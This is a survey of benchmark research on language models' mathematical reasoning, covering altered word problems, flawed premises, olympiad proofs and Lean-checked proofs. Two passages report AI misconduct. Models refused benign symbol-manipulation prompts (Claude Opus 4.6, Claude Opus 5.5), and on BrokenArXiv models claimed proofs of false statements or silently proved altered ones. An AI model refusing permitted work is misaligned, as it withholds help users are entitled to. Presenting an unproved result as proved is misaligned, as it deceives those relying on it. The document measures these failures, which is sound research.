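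On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-120B lost 25 points when it wrote out its steps and 14 when it wrote a program instead. With a program, the computer does the arithmetic, so calculation errors may account for some of the difference. On MATH, though, the model lost slightly more with programs than with written steps.

The researchers also trained two small models on correct programs. Afterwards the models were more consistent across versions of a problem, but the gap in performance between original and altered problems barely changed. Often a model that had failed on some versions of a problem now failed on all of them.

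### When the old method stops working

*MATH-Perturb*, a 2025 benchmark, separates remembered answers from remembered methods. It takes 279 of the hardest MATH problems and gives two altered versions of each. The simple version can be solved the same way as the original, while the hard version needs a different method.

On the hard versions, accuracy fell by 16.5% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models sometimes applied a familiar method without checking whether it still worked. They did this more often when the prompt included the original problem and its solution as an example.

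Models may do worse on the hard versions because the new method is harder to find, so the drop does not prove memorization. People who had never seen the originals might also do worse on the hard versions. Stronger evidence of memorization is that models did worse when given a worked example, since a careful solver should be able to ignore an unhelpful one.

*GSM-SEM* (2026) similarly alters the meaning of grade-school problems as well as their names and numbers. It tests models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5. Accuracy fell most when changes in meaning were combined with other changes.

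### Problems that make no sense

A useful mathematics tutor should object to impossible premises, which an ideal deductive reasoner need not do. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,129 flawed problems to test whether language models do so, almost all altered from problems in GSM8K (682) and MATH (405).

In one original problem, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which leaves him with $800. In the altered version he donates three quarters of the rest, so he has −$200 after the $700 gift. Other problems have missing necessary information, contradictions, misused units, false mathematical assumptions or impossible situations.

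Another model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the responses. A response got one point for identifying and explaining the flaw, half a point for partly identifying it, and no points for missing it.

| Model | Accuracy on the original problems | Score on the flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 Reasoning | 94% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.54 |
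| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89% | 0.27 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more of the original problems than GPT-4o but detected far fewer of the flaws. Similarly, in an example from DeduCE, a larger model from the same family calculated that a village of 33 people had 18,432 vampires. Training on mathematics problems that always have an answer may teach a model to give one even when the problem is flawed.

Reasoning models were better at detecting flaws but sometimes got stuck reasoning about them. One response to Zaid's problem had more than 14,000 tokens of repeated corrections.

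People would disagree about which problems are flawed. A model that calculates that Zaid is $200 short has drawn a valid conclusion, and people do overspend. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems in an earlier version of the benchmark as unrealistic but solvable.

Standard word problems need only arithmetic, while others require the solver to think about the real situation. For example, how many 1-metre planks can Steve cut from four planks of 2.5 metres? Dividing the total of 10 metres by 1 gives 10, but the correct answer is 8, because each original plank leaves half a metre over. Another classic problem gives the number of sheep and goats on a ship and asks for the captain's age. In the original French study, 78% of first- and second-graders combined the numbers to produce an answer.

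Strohmaier and colleagues tested five models on 287 word problems. The newest models, including o3 and GPT-5, solved nearly all the standard problems but still had some trouble when the real-world context was awkward or nonsensical. So language models, like children, can learn that a school problem is supposed to have a numerical answer.

### Which gaps have closed

The strongest models have essentially closed the gap on standard school word problems. Good models also no longer seem to show the large drop in accuracy caused by irrelevant facts, at least on the GSM8K problems where it first attracted attention.

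Changing how a problem is presented has little effect on the best models, even with harder mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 such changes to AIME problems, including odd layouts of the text. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by far more for open models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer most prompts that involved manipulating symbols.

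Some exceptions are odd. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99% of problems right when the text wound back and forth horizontally, but 65% when it did so vertically. The drop seems to come more from trouble reading the text than from trouble with the mathematics.

Typing errors can also lower accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 97 of 100 GSM8K problems. It solved 93 with simulated keyboard errors and 82 with swapped characters. The drop to 93 could easily be chance, but the drop to 82 is probably real.

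It is less clear whether the other gaps have closed. The drops on problems that need a new method were measured on models that are now well over a year old. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models still lose accuracy on some altered competition problems, but its examples are meant to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common failures are. Newer models are much better at noticing contradictory premises, but no model in Ma and colleagues' comparison scored above 0.89.

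When only the numbers in a problem change, the large drops in accuracy that remain are in open models, and faulty answer keys account for part of them. Unclear questions may also cause some shared failures. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), three prompting methods failed identically on some altered problems, and the paper recommends giving those problems to people to check whether the wording is at fault.

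### Humanity's First Exam

The newest evidence on simple questions comes from Google. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November 2026, including the strongest public ones, to find out how often a model answers an easy question correctly on every attempt rather than just once.

The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. To build a family, the researchers first wrote a seed question that an ordinary person could solve but that at least one of five models got wrong in four attempts. They then wrote variants that changed the names, order or layout but kept the same logic, though the correct answer could change. At least one of seven models also had to get each variant wrong.

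Four people tried each seed question without a calculator or other tools, and a family of questions stayed in the set only if at least three of them answered its seed correctly. The researchers then removed families with ambiguous wording, wrong answers or other faults, and kept the seed and three variants from each remaining family. People got 90.8% of the final seed questions right, usually in about a minute.

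#### How the score works

Each model answers every prompt six times. If c of its six answers are correct, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all correct is:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c, and C(6, 4) is 15.

| Correct answers out of six | pass^4 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5/15 = 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/15 |
| 3 or fewer | 0 |

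Family pass^4 is the product of these values for the four prompts in a family, or the chance that 16 answers, four per prompt, are all correct. If a model answers three prompts correctly all six times and the other five times out of six, it scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, so one wrong answer in 24 lowers the family's score by two thirds. The final figure is the average over all 136 families.

#### Scores and repeated failures

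The table below compares the published scores with two calculations. The first assumes that a model's success on one prompt is independent of its success on the others in the family, so it raises the prompt-level pass^4 to the fourth power. The second assumes that all 16 attempts are independent, so it raises single-attempt accuracy to the sixteenth power.

| Model | Single-attempt accuracy | pass^4 for a prompt | Family pass^4 | If prompts were independent | If attempts were independent |
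|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 84.2% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 83.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 77.4% | 48.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 70.1% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 59.4% | 22.9% |
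| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 7.7% | 0.2% |

Every model did far better than it would have if its mistakes had been scattered randomly over all attempts, because a model that gets a prompt wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case, as nearly all its errors came from about 11 prompts that it failed almost every time.

Failing one prompt was only weakly linked to failing the others in the same family. Most models' actual scores were just 2 to 4 points above those expected if failures on each prompt were independent. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. If the models had lacked the underlying skill, they should have failed several prompts in a family.

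Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 18 models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that variant, but 11 on the other three combined. Kelly and colleagues checked the family by hand and found the wording clear, so something about that variant seems unusually hard for language models.

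Refusals also lowered some scores. Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0% if refusals and a few cut-off answers had counted as correct.

The scores have risen quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, had a family pass^4 of 54.2%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

#### Text and pictures

More than half of the prompts include an image, and errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). The overall scores therefore understate the models' reliability at school mathematics. The table gives family pass^4 for each group of tasks.

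| Model | Mathematics and procedures | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 96.0% | 83.7% | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |

The first column covers 40 families. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 98.3% is only possible if it was perfect on 39 families and scored 1/3 on the other, so it made one mistake in 960 attempts. The two Gemini models were perfect on 39 families and failed the other.

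These are excellent results, but only eight of the 40 families are about arithmetic or quantities. The rest involve tasks such as sorting lists, editing strings of letters and following strict formatting rules. Few of the questions resemble a multi-step GSM8K problem.

Scores on this group depend heavily on written reasoning. With the reasoning setting on low, GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 98.3% to 57.2% and Gemini 4 Carbon's from 97.5% to 55.1%, while their vision scores fell by only 7 and 3 points. Extra steps help a model work through a procedure much more than they help it correct a misread picture.

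Some older weaknesses remain. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. In another 132 cases, nearly all from the smallest models, the model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, it worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer.

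The researchers kept only questions that some model had failed, so scores on easy everyday questions should be higher. This selection matters less for comparing new models, since 16 of the 18 came out after the questions were finished. People answered each seed question once and never saw the variants, so there is no human family pass^4 to compare with the models' scores.

The benchmark also grades only final answers. A program removes the model's reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then compares each answer with the key, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning gets full marks. The variants may expose some of these false positives, as a small change to the problem about reflecting a point would.

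## Current models' proofs of new high-school competition problems

A mathematical olympiad is a competition in which students write proofs. Olympiads are a good test for language models because the organizers set new problems every year and the graders read the whole argument. A model whose training ended before a competition can't have seen that year's problems, though it may have seen similar ones. The problems stay new only briefly because people soon post them online with solutions.

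Most of the evidence comes from two competitions. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is the national contest for top high-school students and takes place in March. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) follows in July. Each has six problems worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. The 2026 IMO, in Shanghai, had a record 666 contestants, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). (The MAA is the Mathematical Association of America, which organizes the US team.)

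### An answer that is easy to guess

The first problem of the 2025 IMO shows how an answer differs from a proof. It concerns the points (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1, for a whole number n of at least 3. These points form a triangle with n points along each side. A line is called sunny if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find every possible number of sunny lines among n different lines that together cover all the points.

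With n = 3 there are only six points, so a solver can experiment.

| Sunny lines | Three lines that cover the six points |
|---|---|
| 0 | x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3 |
| 1 | x = 1, x = 2 and a sunny line through (3, 1) |
| 2 | None |
| 3 | A line from each corner to the middle point of the opposite side |

The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every n, which is natural to guess. The guess would get full marks on a test that checks only the final answer.

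A proof has to cover every n and needs an idea that the experiment doesn't provide. The edge of the triangle contains 3n − 3 points. A line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them. If none of the n lines ran along a side, they would cover at most 2n edge points, which is too few when n is more than 3. So at least one line runs along a side, and it isn't sunny. Removing that line and its points leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny ones. Repeating this leads back to n = 3, where a short check of cases rules out two sunny lines. Conversely, adding a line along a side turns each arrangement for n = 3 into one for n = 4, and so on.

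Graders award points for what a solution proves, so the guess alone would earn very little. Checking intermediate values would not help much, as with the numbers on a cube, because the key step is an argument about all possible arrangements.

*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes how coordinators decide the marks at the IMO. They use confidential marking schemes, hear from the team leaders, and discuss solutions with one another to keep the marks consistent.

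### The olympiads of 2025

In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 leading reasoning models on that year's USAMO problems, and most scored under 5%. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best model released before the contest also scored just under 5%, or about 2 points out of 42.

*MathArena* (2025) found that the best models of the same generation often beat the top 1% of human participants in the numerical-answer contests it covered, but scored below 25% on the USAMO, which requires proofs. In spring 2025, then, a high score on numerical answers was very poor evidence that a model could write a proof.

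Four months later, Google and OpenAI each announced that its AI system had scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, enough for a gold medal. Both systems solved five of the six problems. Five human contestants got full marks, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

The public could not use these models. Google entered an advanced version of Gemini, and the IMO's president confirmed its score. OpenAI used an unreleased experimental model and had three former IMO medallists grade its proofs. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, like the contestants, with no internet access or other tools.

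Public models did much worse on the same problems, scoring below 40% in MathArena's tests. But in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang reached the gold-medal level with three public models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, by having the model check and revise its own proofs. Much of the difference in scores therefore came from the procedure used with the model.

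People reasonably complained about how the companies ran these tests. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the IMO's president said the organization could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped. According to the coordinator's account, company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to judge proofs on the spot, which is far from the usual process.

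How much progress the medals showed is also debatable. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. A score of 35 was therefore unsurprising for a good system and revealed little about its limits. Epoch AI's *Math competitions*, however, points to a gain in reliability. Earlier models had solved problems of similar difficulty at least once over several attempts, but the gold-medal systems solved all three problems at one of the higher difficulty levels with a single submission each.

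### The olympiads of 2026

Public models caught up within a year. On the March 2026 USAMO, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. Beyond Benchmarks averages repeated attempts rather than taking the best one, so a user could expect a similar score from a single attempt.

A Gemini model drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and the researchers rewrote much of it because some drafts did not allow for small variations on valid methods. Three models then graded each proof, and the lowest score counted. People reviewed every solution, though for the two geometry problems they mostly relied on the faults that the models had found. The human review affected the scores less than the choice of judge did. Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 66.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the only judge, but its final score was 47.0%.

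AI models then achieved perfect scores at the IMO in July. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported on 22 July that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote was the first to do so. Huawei announced another perfect score. Only seven of the 666 contestants got perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

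The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) has the most useful comparison of public models. It gives IMO totals for five models, both in their providers' own coding agents and in AutoFyn, a program that has a model work in many rounds. Each round starts a new session with condensed notes from earlier rounds, and a reviewer has to examine any new work. The scores for the bottom three models are averages of three runs.

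| Model | Provider's agent | AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |

The cutoff for a gold medal was 29 points. Claude Fable 5 was a general-access model rather than a special competition system, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model describes it as the company's most capable such model. So by July 2026, anyone with an account could get a complete set of IMO proofs.

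These marks are unofficial. A leading model that had not written the proof audited each run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The standard was still strict. A proof got 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if it left any essential step unproved.

The three weaker models reached the gold cutoff only with AutoFyn. The report doesn't isolate the reason, since the two setups differ in running time, access to tools and number of agents. Extra rounds weren't enough for Problem 3, which none of the weaker models solved in any of their 18 runs.

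Cheap models may now be good enough for a gold medal too. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points for 12 cents, about 1/140 of what Claude Fable 5 cost. The median contestant scored 16. Cline's evidence is weaker because the company sells a coding agent, used AI to grade the proofs, and reports the best scores on each problem.

### One submission chosen from hundreds

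Like a contestant, an AI system submits one solution to each problem, but it may have written hundreds of others first. Even a model that proves a problem in 1% of its attempts would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one proof in 384 independent attempts. The difficulty is then recognizing a correct proof among all the attempts.

Nvidia's entry in the 2026 IMO worked this way, and it is unusually well documented. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe how three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron model attacked each problem:

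1. The three versions write 384 proofs between them, using eight different sets of instructions. One set asks for smaller results to prove first, for example, and another asks for a search for counterexamples.
2. Two of the versions judge each proof eight times each. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments call it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the best, adds the judges' criticisms, and asks for 192 revised proofs. It can repeat this until it has completed eight rounds.
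4. All three versions score the remaining candidates from 0 to 7, for a total of 48 scores per candidate. The system submits the proof with the highest average.

A single problem could therefore involve up to 1,728 proofs. The system did not use the internet, a formal proof checker or any other tools. The official graders gave it 30 points, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6.

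The system finalized its four correct proofs within 76 minutes. The remaining time before the deadline did not help with the other two problems. Nvidia let the search continue afterwards, and after more than eight hours it produced a better solution to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7, but no better solution to Problem 3.

The Nemotron judges and a separate panel of models both estimated a total of about 32 points. The two-point overestimate came entirely from the two unsolved problems, so both groups scored the same proofs too generously. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot, which a larger panel would not have fixed.

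In tests on other problems, doubling the attempts by one version of Nemotron also helped little, but a second version solved problems that the first could not. Attempts by the same model are evidently not independent, so the 98% in the example above is too optimistic for a real system.

Similar procedures have helped other models. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a workflow of solving, reviewing and revising with which Kimi K3, an open model, earned full marks on the 2026 IMO. The workflow also made the gap between open and closed models much narrower.

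The same pattern appeared on harder mathematics in June 2026, when a group of mathematicians tested AI systems on ten research problems. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. A university system built around the same model, which could consult other companies' models when stuck, solved six or seven. (The ranges reflect proofs that were close to the threshold for acceptance.)

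### Answer scores and proof scores

Beyond Benchmarks lists each model's average on competitions with final answers alongside its USAMO score. The last column below is the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs | Proofs minus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | +5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | +12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | −11.4 |
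| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | −15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | −21.3 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | −21.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | −31.3 |

The two columns cover different problems, so the size of each gap means little by itself. Proofs were not easier than final answers for GPT-5.4. The final-answer competitions include questions that the researchers chose because the leading models of August 2025 had failed them, which lowers the scores in the first column. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the ordinary final-answer competitions.

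Comparing models is safer, because they were all tested on the same two sets of problems. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4 points apart on answers but 48 points apart on proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly better than GPT-5.4 at answers but 21 points worse at proofs. So in spring 2026, answer scores were still a poor guide to which of two good models would write better proofs.

The gap has narrowed most for the strongest models. In 2025, even the best public models scored below 25% on USAMO proofs, and a year later OpenAI's scored close to full marks. Anthropic's models seem to have followed within months, going from under half marks on the USAMO with Claude Opus 4.6 to full marks on the IMO with Claude Fable 5. That comparison is rough because the later test used a different contest, different graders and a coding agent.

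Scores on IMO-ProofBench, a bigger set of proof problems, varied widely between systems. Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, a list of published scores from March 2026, gives 91.9% on the advanced problems for Aletheia, a Google research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. Google's ordinary Gemini 3 Pro scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 35.7%. GPT-5.4 is not on the list, but the public models of that spring were therefore much less reliable on hard proofs than its USAMO score alone suggests.

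None of these comparisons grades both the answer and the proof for the same problem. The studies in which people read solutions with correct answers do, but they only cover models from 2024 and 2025. They would be fairly easy to repeat with olympiad problems that have a definite answer, such as the one about sunny lines, by reporting how often a model got the answer right and how often it also proved it.

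### Claiming to prove false statements

A model that can't find a proof may still write something that looks like one. In the sunny-line problem, for example, a tester could ask for a proof that exactly two lines can be sunny. No valid proof exists, and a good response would explain why.

BrokenArXiv, one of the tests in Beyond Benchmarks, asks a model to prove a plausible statement from research mathematics that a recent paper has shown to be false. A response gets 3 points for recognizing that the statement is false, 2 for admitting that the proof is incomplete or impossible to find, 1 for proving a different statement without saying so, and 0 for claiming to have proved the original. The score is the share of available points, so a model that always said it could not find a proof would get 66.7%.

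In 168 responses to the August 2026 version, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and reported that it couldn't prove the statement in the other 91. It also presented all 13 of its wrong answers on a separate set of research questions as guesses.

Other current models are less careful. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% on the October version, an average of about 1.2 points per response, so at least 40% of its responses must have scored 0 or 1. This means it often claimed a proof it didn't have, or changed the statement in a way that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2%.

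Asking a model to criticize and revise its own work only partly fixes the problem. On the March version, up to two rounds of revision raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 13.8% to 34.8%, but GLM 5.1 barely improved. The models tended to patch a faulty proof instead of questioning the statement. This is a weakness of revision methods that work well on olympiad problems, where the statement to be proved is always true.

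### Machine-checked proofs

AI agents have also written proofs far longer than any olympiad solution. In autumn 2026, Anthropic published a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups. People had already proved both theorems, but the agents had to write out the arguments in enough detail for a program to check every step.

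The longest of these proofs is of the Riemann hypothesis, an open question about prime numbers. Alpöge developed it with Claude and announced it in November 2026. It is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker, and has about 17.4 million lines, according to *ProofVMM* (2026).

Without a checker, errors would ruin a proof of 17.4 million lines. GPT-5 made roughly one mistake in 9,800 steps when adding long lists of numbers. At that rate, counting each line as one step, the proof would contain almost 1,800 mistakes.

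The checker makes long proofs more achievable because it catches each mistake before later steps depend on it. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time. Without help, it would complete 100 steps with no mistakes about once in 38,000 tries. If a program rejects every wrong step and the model tries again, it needs only about 111 attempts at single steps (100 ÷ 0.9) to finish the proof. A longer proof then takes proportionally more attempts, instead of becoming far less likely to succeed.

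Agents can therefore sustain extremely long valid deductions when a program rejects the bad steps. The length of the finished proof is weak evidence about how often they reason correctly without that check, because a fairly unreliable reasoner could produce a flawless proof with enough retries.

Retrying is not enough by itself, because the checker can reject a step but the agents still have to find a better one and plan the overall argument. Beyond Benchmarks asked current models to prove 53 recent research results in Lean, with access to the checker. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, proved 47.2% of them. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%, although it answered more than 90% of research questions correctly when it only had to give a final answer. Writing in Lean is a separate skill, so this gap does not measure faulty reasoning alone.

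Review between attempts can make a large difference here too. The workflow in Humanize Olympiad Agents proved 251 of 304 statements in one Lean benchmark, while GPT-5.6's official result was 112. It also proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, which is based on a competition for university students.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, so a valid proof of the wrong statement would pass. ProofVMM mentions a formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in which an assumption about derivatives had changed without anyone pointing it out. The paper therefore recommends auditing the statement separately from the proof. This is much less work than reading 17.4 million lines, but it requires a person or model who understands the mathematics.

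A related problem is that when a model translates its ordinary proof into a formal one, the formal version may prove only part of the original argument. *Magenta* (2026), a system tested on the 2026 IMO problems, adds a final judge that compares the two versions and marks the solution as incomplete if the Lean proof omits an argument. This comparison again relies on a model's judgment.

Olympiad proofs in ordinary language are better evidence of unaided reasoning than machine-checked proofs, especially when the score is an average over single attempts, as with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the USAMO. These proofs are long, with few or no serious gaps, and nobody corrected the models along the way. For the machine-checked proofs, it would help to know how often Lean accepted an agent's first attempt at a step, which would be a better measure of the agents' own reliability than the number of lines.
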